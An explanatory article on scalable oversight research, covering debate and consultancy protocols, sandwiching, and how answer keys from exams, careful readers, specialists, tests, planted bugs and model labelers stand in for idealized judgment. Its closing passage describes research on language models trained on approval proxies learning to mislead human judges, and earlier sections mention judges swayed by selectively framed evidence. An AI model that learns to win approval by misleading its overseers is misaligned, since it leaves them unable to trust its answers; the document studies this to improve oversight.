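# Expert gold labels as stand-ins for idealized judgment in AI oversight experiments

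## What oversight experiments try to measure

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to reliably supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Researchers design procedures to help a person, or a weaker AI model in a person's place, decide whether a stronger system's answer is right. They test these procedures on questions that have an accepted answer, such as an expert's verdict or a verified fact. But they often want to know whether a procedure leads people to the conclusion that a well-informed, unhurried and unbiased judge would reach. The accepted answer stands in for that conclusion, and it is a better substitute on some questions than on others.

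The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designers might want to train it on how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result. Users can't spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The limit in this example is time, since the user could tell good work from bad after a long enough look. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that later papers tend to cite, which concerns systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The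 limit there is the overseer's ability, and extra time alone may not make up for it.

Both versions of the problem matter for training because developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model learns to produce whatever raters score highly, so if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, it learns to sound truthful. Scalable oversight is meant to fix this, but so far the evidence that it can comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production.

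### Judges, protocols and baselines

In these experiments, the judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict the researchers are trying to improve. The oversight protocol is the set procedure for reaching that verdict. Researchers usually compare protocols by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answers the experimenters treat as correct.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, the best-known protocol. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in short, alternating statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that a debater facing a competent opponent therefore does best by being honest.

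*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a baseline called consultancy to measure what the opponent adds in a debate. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, while the judge asks questions. The even split imitates a worst case of training on human ratings and gives the judge the same starting odds as a debate between one right answer and one wrong one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a simpler comparison in which the judge answers without help.

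### Three standards for a verdict

Judge accuracy compares a verdict with a recorded answer. Interpreting that comparison requires distinguishing three things that the phrase "the right verdict" can conflate. The actual verdict is what the judge in the experiment concludes, given their actual knowledge, time and biases. Idealized judgment is what the same judge would conclude with the relevant knowledge, enough time to think and those biases corrected. Ground truth is the fact of the matter, where there is one. An experimenter can record an actual verdict and can sometimes establish the ground truth. Idealized judgment is harder to determine because it depends on what the judge would conclude under conditions that do not exist.

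*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an OpenAI paper urging psychologists and other social scientists to work on AI safety, explains why researchers would aim for idealized judgment even though it is hard to pin down. A simple way to teach an AI system what people value is to ask many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train on the answers. But direct answers can be wrong for several reasons. People have cognitive and ethical biases, and their quick answers mostly reflect fast heuristic thinking when they should also reflect slower deliberation. People also lack knowledge, and some questions require more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Even with all the facts, people have a limited capacity to reason, and no one could work out the best transit system for a city in their head.

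Their remaining reason is that what counts as correct may vary between communities. In a trust game experiment, an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community, the right conduct may be to return at least half. An experimenter could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, whereas asking how much most trustees do return would show only what is common. Both answers might be different in another community.

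Irving and Askell hold that a right answer is still a meaningful concept in all these cases, even though the person cannot supply it. They define it as the answer the person would give with all the knowledge in the world, as long as they liked to think, and someone pointing out their biases in a way that helped them avoid them. Irving and Askell call this "reflective equilibrium" and hold that it is what an AI system should learn.

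The phrase "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he had in mind a person who adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to one another until they agree, after weighing all the principles that might plausibly fit and the arguments for them. The encyclopedia calls the pure form of this "an impossibly demanding method", and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it. Irving and Askell's version leaves out the principles and only lists handicaps to remove. Rawls wanted the process to begin from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and stand to gain nothing from the result. An experimenter could arrange these less demanding conditions.

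Irving and Askell are cautious about their own definition. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, so removing the errors may not reveal a settled set of preferences. They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good, however much they reflect. Local correctness adds another difficulty, because removing one person's limits does not settle which community's norm should apply. For some questions, each judge may therefore have a different idealized judgment.

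How idealized judgment relates to ground truth depends on the question. On questions of fact the two should agree, because a person who knew everything would know whether a bone is broken. On questions of value, there may be no truth beyond the idealized judgment. Irving and Askell leave open whether actions can be good in some objective sense that most people fail to recognize, but they note that this kind of goodness cannot be a training target. If they are right, idealized judgment is the highest standard available for questions of value.

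Debate is their candidate for approximating it with judges as they are. A simplified model from Irving and colleagues makes clear what the approximation consists of. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on a question *q*, 1 for yes and 0 for no, after one debater has argued *x* for yes and the other has replied *y*. With perfect play the answer is yes exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

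that is, when some opening argument survives every possible reply. The judge reads a single exchange, yet the outcome depends on how the judge would have responded to all of them. Longer debates reach harder questions. If the judge can do only polynomial-time computation, a lone adviser can help with problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, while debates of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class (as most theorists believe) of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

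Debate also has a weakness in this model, since *H* remains the judge. If the judge accepts bad arguments and no reply can change their mind, perfect play leads to whatever the bad arguments support. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of those below it, though they call the threshold only an intuition. Recent results at least fit the idea that the judge matters. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance.

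### A worked example: was it malpractice?

Irving and Askell give deciding whether a particular injury constitutes medical malpractice as an example of a question that demands expertise most people lack. The three standards each treat this example differently. Suppose a radiologist passes a chest X-ray as clear. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer, and a second look at the old film finds a faint shadow where the tumor was. Should the radiologist have caught it?

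An actual verdict might come from a layperson on a jury. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, as saying that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. This is hindsight bias, and medical training does not remove the influence of a known outcome. In June 2023, for *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center scored the diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Each case had two versions, identical except for a final sentence that revealed a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the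 patient did badly. The supervisors were grading trainees and had no liability to decide, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom.

An idealized judge would know the radiology and the law, have as long as they need with the film, and give the later cancer no more weight than it deserves. They would try to work out how visible the shadow was on the day to a competent reader who had no reason to look there. This case is awkward for Irving and Askell's definition, because a judge with all the knowledge in the world also knows how the case ended. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes how reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time. The added knowledge can therefore worsen the bias that the idealization is supposed to remove.

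Several parts of the question have a ground truth: whether the tumor was on the film, whether earlier treatment would have spared the patient the injury, what proportion of competent radiologists would have missed the shadow, and what the statutes and past rulings contain. These are matters of fact even where nobody can now determine them, and the effect of earlier treatment is especially hard to determine.

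Whether the radiologist's miss was negligent or understandable is a value judgment. If an audit showed that three radiologists in ten would have overlooked the shadow, someone would still have to decide whether that is common enough to excuse the one who did. A court can settle this for legal purposes, but its ruling is still the judgment of actual people who have limited time and are themselves prone to hindsight. An experimenter who scored lay judges against the ruling would be measuring how often they agreed with the court.

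### Why experiments begin with known answers

People want oversight for questions like the malpractice case, but these are also the questions on which it is hardest to tell whether oversight has worked. Irving and Askell would like to use debate on problems that have no other source of truth, because where one exists, developers could train models on it directly. Without one, however, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the correct answer. They therefore propose starting in simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. A debate then succeeds if the winning argument was the one for the known truth.

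Irving and Askell therefore put "True answers are known" first in their list of nine criteria for choosing a debate task. This criterion can conflict with some of the others. False answers have to be plausible, which rules out questions with obvious answers, and ideally the tasks should resemble the real ones in science, mathematics or ethics that people will want AI to handle. Irving and Askell acknowledge that tests of ethical bias may make reliable ground truth harder to find, especially on subjects where people disagree.

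The experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much a known answer simplifies an oversight experiment. The debaters were programs that could see an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. Because AI systems that reason better than people were not available, the researchers instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Almost anyone who saw the whole image would name the digit correctly, so the idealized judgment, the ground truth and the dataset label, which differ in the malpractice case, are for practical purposes the same here. Debate only had to make up for the judge's missing information. The researchers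 remarked that it is easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Irving and Askell's next step up is to have two specialists debate in front of a layperson, on a question whose answer the specialists or their field agree on. They call such an answer "only approximate truth", but good enough for informative experiments. In an informal trial at OpenAI, the specialists debated how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems. No proof settles this question, and the correct answer rested partly on the debaters' own expert opinion. Every judge picked the honest debater, and so came to share the belief both specialists already held. The answer an experiment treats as correct is its gold label, which can be a checked fact or, as in this trial, an opinion that specialists share.

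A judge can match the gold label without judging well. Guessing between two options would produce a match half the time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a subtler possibility, that an exchange can lead the overseer to verify the right proposition while true but selectively framed evidence gives them a skewed reading that affects later judgments. Scoring against the gold label would count that verdict as a success. Idealized judgment also requires the judge to weigh the evidence properly, and to do the same on the next question, even if nobody yet knows the answer.

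## What a gold label is and who supplies it

A dataset's gold labels, one for each question, make up its answer key. Many oversight experiments use a key in place of the experts in the original plan. That plan, Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal known as sandwiching, has non-experts work with a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and has experts check the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues instead scored their participants against the published keys of two question sets, MMLU and QuALITY. They call this a relaxation of the design and acknowledge that without experts it is harder to measure how good the result could have been. An expert could also have looked at how participants reached their answers, not just whether the answers matched the key.

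A gold label's authority may come from an examiner, a group of careful readers, specialists who check one another, a computer test, an error the experimenter planted, or a model that imitates human raters. Ordinary judges fall short of an idealized judge mainly through ignorance, haste and bias, and each source of labels makes up for only part of that shortfall.

### Exam keys

The simplest way to get an answer key is to take it from an exam. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compiled MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Because the students only collected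 the questions, the labels are as authoritative as the people who wrote the questions.

An examiner usually knows the subject, has had time to check the answer and has no stake in a later experiment on AI. The examiner's answer is therefore much less likely than an ordinary judge's to reflect ignorance or haste, but it still follows a particular syllabus. One MMLU question concerns an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a sign forbidding salesmen and drives up to a hermit's house, where a buried explosive charge injures him. Whether he can recover damages depends on which jurisdiction's law applies, and the answer key gives the answer that law students are expected to choose on the exam.

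Hendrycks and colleagues put expert accuracy on MMLU at about 89.8%, compared with 34.5% for crowdworkers without special training and 25% for guessing. They based the expert figure on the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates, around 87% for the medical licensing exams, rather than giving experts the questions. Where they had no such scores, they made an educated guess. Their estimate describes how well strong candidates do on the exams, not whether a panel of experts would endorse the answer key. When Bowman and colleagues tried MMLU questions on people in 2022, they found recurring formatting errors, and the dataset's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones.

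Some MMLU labels are based on widely shared moral intuitions rather than an examiner's knowledge. The philosophy questions include everyday moral scenarios from an earlier dataset, ETHICS, which tests whether models can predict these intuitions. Such a label counts as correct because many people share the intuition, so a bias that most people have would be recorded in the answer key as the right answer.

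### Readers with unlimited time

Some questions need no examiner because anyone who reads a text carefully can answer them. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected such questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, mostly public-domain science fiction. They hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten four-choice questions. To find out which questions a reader could answer by skimming, the researchers had five crowdworkers try each one, with 40 seconds to search the text and another five seconds to choose an answer. Writers earned a bonus for questions that most of these crowdworkers got wrong but unhurried readers got right.

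The labels come mainly from readers who had no time limit. Three crowdworkers, or five for the parts of the dataset reserved for testing, read the whole text and answered every question about it. They also marked whether each question had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues combined these answers with the writer's own and took the majority choice as the gold label. They dropped a question if no answer received more than half of the votes, or if most readers found it ambiguous or unanswerable. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The gold label differs from the writer's answer on 274 questions.

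Pang and colleagues then gave 367 of the questions to people who had not worked on those texts before, and three people answered each question. Their majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. The match rate was 89.1% on the harder half of the dataset, the 3,360 questions that most hurried readers had missed, and 97.0% on the easier half.

This procedure removes haste and ignorance of the text, and the questions require no other knowledge. It does less about bias, because a misreading that most readers share becomes the gold label. The pay scheme may even have encouraged readers to follow the majority. They earned $6.50 for a text and its 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their rating of the question's clarity matched the majority. The average bonus was $8.13, so more than half of their average pay depended on agreeing with other readers.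 This mostly rewards careful reading, which is the easiest way to agree with other careful readers, but on an ambiguous question it rewards guessing what the others will choose.

### Specialists who check specialists

Labeling a question in quantum physics or organic chemistry takes expertise as well as careful reading. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of difficult science questions labeled by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 questions with four possible answers each, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question, the writer could then revise it, and a third specialist tried the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with unrestricted web access.

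The non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average but chose the writer's answer only 34% of the time, nine points better than guessing. The specialists chose it 65% of the time. A specialist who disagrees with the writer may have made a mistake or may have found a flaw in the question, so the 65% is difficult to interpret. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialists explained how they had gone wrong. Counting these cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

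Most AI evaluations on GPQA use its Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. A question qualified if most non-experts got it wrong and either both specialists chose the writer's answer or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Two specialists guessing at random would both pick the writer's answer only one time in sixteen, so chance agreement should be uncommon. Agreement for the wrong reason is harder to rule out, since specialists with similar training may share a misconception.

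Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) rechecked the 198 Diamond questions while building *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of correct and flawed solutions for oversight research. Their 20 validators, 17 of whom had doctorates, disagreed with the question writers on seven questions, which the team marked as unreliable.

Specialist checking removes ignorance as a source of error, and haste too if the specialists take their time, but specialists can still be swayed. For another of the datasets, Recchia and colleagues asked clinicians to answer 319 questions from a medical exam set and evaluate GPT-4's answer to each, without seeing the key. The clinicians could look things up online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. From question 150 onward, Recchia and colleagues warned them that the model had answered only 20% of this set correctly. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions,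 agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after it, while agreement with the exam key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The later questions do not seem to have been easier, because the other clinicians, who divided the same questions among themselves, matched the key about equally often before and after the warning. The clinician who answered every question seems to have been giving the model's answers too much credit before the warning. Any specialist's label may similarly depend on what the specialist saw or heard beforehand.

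### What the filters do

QuALITY and GPQA Diamond both exclude questions on which informed people disagree, so the agreement in the finished datasets is largely a result of how they were built. The specialists' 65% score on GPQA better indicates how often experts agree on hard science questions than their score on Diamond, which includes only questions on which experts agreed. Likewise, a judge's accuracy on either dataset applies to questions that informed people tend to answer alike. It is unknown how well the same protocol would work on the excluded questions, for which a single label might not mean much.

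For their debate experiment, Michael and colleagues took questions from the harder half of QuALITY on which every unhurried reader had chosen the gold label. They limited their results to questions that the readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of the text to answer. They also cut the four answers to two, the gold label and the wrong answer that readers had most often named as the best distractor. Even so, when the debaters, who had the full story, rated the labels after each debate, they called the label totally ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time. Unanimous agreement among three or five readers evidently does not guarantee that later readers will find the question clear.

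Michael and colleagues handled the remaining ambiguity by telling judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. This gives even a badly worded question a right answer, but judges may reach it by guessing what the writer had in mind or what mistakes the writer might have made. Michael and colleagues point out that this instruction would not carry over to a debate system answering users' questions, where the meaning of an ambiguous question depends on the user's situation, reasons for asking, values and goals.

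Filtering for difficulty can work against filtering for agreement. Hurried readers may miss a question because it is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, so selecting the questions they missed tends to select some doubtful labels too. QuALITY shows signs of this. Unhurried readers called 95.1% of the easier questions answerable and unambiguous, but only 92.8% of the harder ones, and the new readers matched the key less often on the harder half. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since hard questions are hard for careful readers too. GPQA Diamond is selective in the same way, because it keeps questions that most non-experts answered differently from the writer, but it also requires specialists to agree, which gives it some protection.

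One of the datasets by Recchia and colleagues records disagreement between reviewers instead of discarding it. At least two reviewers read every sentence in a set of arguments written by language models about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Where a sentence had two reviewers, its label is "flawed" if both objected to it, "correct" if neither did, and "ambiguous" if only one did. In the surgical arguments, 479 of 2,383 sentences, or one in five, were labeled ambiguous. Experimenters can leave these sentences out or study how judges handle them, a choice they don't have with a dataset that holds only the agreed answers.

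### Tests, parsers and proofs

A computer can supply a label by running a check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out mistakes in code to help human raters. In a side experiment, they took many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems, ran each problem's tests on them, and paired solutions that passed with solutions that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Since the label came from the tests, no reviewer's haste or bias could affect it. It still depends on whoever wrote the tests, because a program can pass them all and fail in a case they don't cover.

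Recchia and colleagues ran tests to confirm that each of their deliberately broken programs failed, and then asked two programmers to judge every solution. A programmer who thought a solution was wrong had to supply a test case that it failed, and one who thought it was right had to supply four that it passed. On 32 of the roughly 650 problems, the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science decided. Recchia and colleagues also removed two problems whose output depended on which interpreter ran the program.

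A mechanical check can be consistent and still build a disputed convention into the answer key. Each Lojban question in the dataset with sentence labels pairs a sentence accepted by a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, with a scrambled version of it. One of the two expert reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither sentence was correct. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree substantially about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answer was clearly the better of the two. Recchia and colleagues kept the 18 questions but marked them as inferior so that other researchers could decide whether to use them.

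A computer-checked proof is the strictest gold label, because it establishes the formal statement beyond reasonable doubt. Someone still has to decide whether that statement captures the intended question.

### Planted errors

Experimenters can also know the answer because they created the problem. In the main CriticGPT experiments, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and had to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Raters who later compared critiques of the code could read the contractor's description, and one question they answered was whether each critique had pointed out that bug.

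A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows it is there without needing expertise or time to find it. Knowing about the bug also makes critiques easier to rate. Raters agreed more about whether a critique included the planted bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which critique was better when they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a reference bug.

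The description covers only the bug that the contractor planted, but the code may also contain mistakes that ChatGPT made. For these, raters had to rely on their own judgment, which CriticGPT was supposed to improve. Contractors also tended to rate their own descriptions, which McAleese and colleagues call gold critiques, more highly than independent raters did, perhaps partly out of pride of authorship. They occasionally conceded, though, that a model's critique was more helpful or comprehensive than theirs.

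Planted errors also differ from natural ones. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's work, and harder for people to find. CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A critic can therefore do well on planted errors and still miss some of the mistakes that models actually make.

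Despite these drawbacks, a researcher who plants an error knows where it is and can compare it with the judge's reason for rejecting the answer. A list of correct answers doesn't allow this check. Recchia and colleagues observe that most oversight experiments record only whether the judge accepted or rejected an answer. A judge who rejects a flawed solution may have found the flaw or may have objected to something harmless.

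For this purpose, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to the Diamond questions that argued for a wrong answer. Specialists revised 165 of the 198 drafts, aiming for errors that could fool a non-expert with time to search the internet and use a calculator. Each solution comes with the number of its first wrong step. The specialists were told to make that step clear enough that other specialists would ideally pick the same one, so agreement is again part of the design.

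The same researchers had GPT-4 insert errors into worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance, and kept 95 after checking them by hand. In four of these, the faulty reasoning still led to the correct answer. Accepting one of these four would count as a success if judges were scored on the final answer, but as a failure if they were scored on the reasoning.

### Labels made by a model

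Expert time is expensive, so some researchers have experts label a small set of examples and a model label the rest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, used reference scores for 54 code directories to improve a language model that scores code quality from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions, and Wahi compared the resulting scores with the reference scores. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the directories on four qualities and overall, settling disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39.

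The paper's wording often obscures where its labels came from. In the introduction, Wahi writes that expert human reviewers have already rated the codebases. Later passages refer to 54 "expert-labeled repositories" and report that exact agreement "with human experts" rose from 42.6% to 51.9% across all of them. The 51.9% mostly measures how often one model agreed with another, because a model supplied most of the labels. Wahi explains the model's role only in a section on the origin of the labels, and says there that calling them "expert human labels" would therefore be wrong.

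The mixture of human and model labels also makes one of Wahi's findings harder to interpret. The instructions reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used to tune them, but 51.9% on all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the instructions had adapted to those 15 directories and worked less well elsewhere. If both figures describe the same scores, the instructions matched the label on about 12 of the 15 tuning directories, which had human labels, and on about 16 of the other 39 (41%), which had model labels. Some of the drop could therefore come from the labeling model scoring code differently from the engineers, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

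A model can label any number of directories without tiring, but it may have its own biases. In one of Wahi's examples, a service kept allocating memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The model under evaluation praised the code as idiomatic and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. If the labeling model were equally lenient, the gold labels would contain the same error, and judges would score well for repeating it. The average gap of 0.3 points is limited reassurance, because it measures how closely the labeling model matched the scores it had been tuned to match.

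Wahi argues against treating a model's verdict as the final authority but acknowledges that the paper's own benchmark relies on one for most of its labels. Wahi explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

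## Sandwiching and assisted question answering

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching without an answer key. She wanted researchers to use existing models to practice supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had trained on so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it tended to imitate them. Cotra called tasks like giving health advice "fuzzy" because nobody can write a program that scores them the way the rules of Go decide who has won, which left researchers with no simple signal to train the model on.

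Cotra suggested sandwiching the model between two groups of people on a fuzzy task, then finding ways to help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. This design uses the experts' conclusions as the standard. A commenter on the post wrote that the experts should stay out of training entirely, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more. If researchers trained the model on expert advice, they would learn little about supervising a model that no expert can correct.

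Another comment compared the weaker group to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows roughly what they want but little about the law, while the lawyer, who stands in for the model, knows the law but not what the owner wants. The best expert to check the contract would be an owner who also knew contract law. An expert in a sandwiching experiment therefore has to share the participants' aims as well as know more than they do. Idealized judgment has a similar requirement, since it is the conclusion the judge would reach with better knowledge. This requirement is easy to overlook with exam questions, where everyone wants the same thing from an answer.

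### Three parties and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The expert evaluators have the skills and knowledge to oversee the task and do so in good faith. The model has most of the same abilities but does not use them reliably, so it does worse than the experts on a straightforward test. The non-expert participants understand the task and also act in good faith, but they lack some skill or knowledge needed to do the task reliably or to tell whether the model has done it. They may use any method that does not rely on help from the experts or on anything the experts have already written.

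In their version of Cotra's example, a group of people with no medical training tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The group might ask the model the same thing in many ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. This might not work, and the participants have no direct way to find out.

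The experiment then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the participants prompt or train the model, check the results and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review the finished model's behavior and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The aim is a method that people can apply correctly on the first attempt, because overseers of a system that outperforms every expert would have no outer loop to correct them.

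The comparison with an expert-supervised model helps researchers tell where a failure came from. Suppose the participants' model gives poor advice about a rare disease. If the experts' model gives equally poor advice, the underlying model probably lacks the knowledge, and a better oversight method would not have helped. If the experts' model gives good advice, the underlying model had the knowledge but the participants failed to elicit it.

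### Labels in place of experts

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The researchers also scored answers against existing keys, a step they call "Labels in Place of Experts", instead of comparing the results with an expert-supervised model. An answer key cannot show whether a wrong answer about a rare disease came from the model's limits or the participants' failure. Bowman and colleagues argue that progress under these simpler conditions is still progress on the general problem, and they expect researchers to restore the missing parts as promising methods emerge.

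They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and assigned five to MMLU and five to QuALITY. Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. On QuALITY they had five minutes per question, although reading one of the stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. The time limit made non-experts of people who could otherwise have answered the questions, a shortcut that a comment on Cotra's post had suggested.

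The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and reset the conversation to clear its memory, which let them check whether it would repeat a claim. They then chose one of four answers and rated their confidence. Surge AI paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

Bowman and colleagues left one participant from each group out of the results. Without help, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Both beat the model's best result. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The design gave a reason to exclude them, because people who outperform the model do not fit the non-expert role. But the model was also least likely to help these participants, and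 the researchers acknowledge that removing them made it harder to see cases where assistance fails.

The table gives the accuracy of the remaining participants and of the model. The combined answers come from a vote of all four participants in a group, weighted by their confidence.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four participants alone, combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
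| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved questions first | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants with model, combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published figures) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the average participant gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The two conditions used different questions, and chance alone can move a score on a sample of 100 by around eight points in either direction. The gains over unassisted participants are too large for chance to explain, but the lead of about ten points over the model's best result is less certain.

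In the bottom row, the 93.5% for QuALITY was measured, but the 90% for MMLU is the dataset authors' estimate, which Bowman and colleagues describe as the hypothesized performance of a committee of experts. The 12-point gap between the assisted participants and the experts on MMLU is therefore partly a guess. Both figures describe how well people answer the questions themselves, whereas sandwiching calls for a measure of how well the model does under expert supervision.

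### What participants learned from the key

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could tell which strategies worked and would try a wider range of them. They acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is deciding without feedback when a method has become reliable enough to use. In the full design, participants make this decision without seeing gold labels. The inner loop ends when they are convinced that the model performs well, and part of the test is whether they are right.

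Participants do not seem to have learned much about the subject matter from the feedback. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was 0.7%. The unassisted condition came second, so any general learning would also have favored it and made the model's help look smaller than it was.

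Participants may still have learned how far to trust the model. On MMLU, they came to rely on it for facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask whether each answer choice was true or false, resetting the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and searched for them in the story. An overseer without an answer key could use the same techniques but would find it harder to learn which ones to trust.

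Even with this feedback, participants were sometimes confidently wrong. Their combined answer had the highest possible confidence on 84 MMLU questions and was wrong on 19% of them. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check them. The researchers concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use. They also note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect already been trained on the task, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in a model's training.

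### Training a model on approval

The assistant in that experiment was not trying to get wrong answers past anyone in particular. A model trained to win its judges' approval could be harder to check, and an answer key lets researchers measure how much harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three signals in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer, and usually comes from untimed experts, often several together. The human reward is an individual's rating under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward. The oracle reward is close to idealized judgment, while the human reward is an actual verdict.

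The researchers chose two tasks for which they could compute the oracle reward automatically. On QuALITY, with the options cut to two, a small language model chose an answer and argued for it, and they checked the answer against the answer key. On APPS, a set of programming problems, another small model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The researchers then trained the models further on rewards that imitate human approval. For QuALITY they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had usually written two or three simple tests to check a program.

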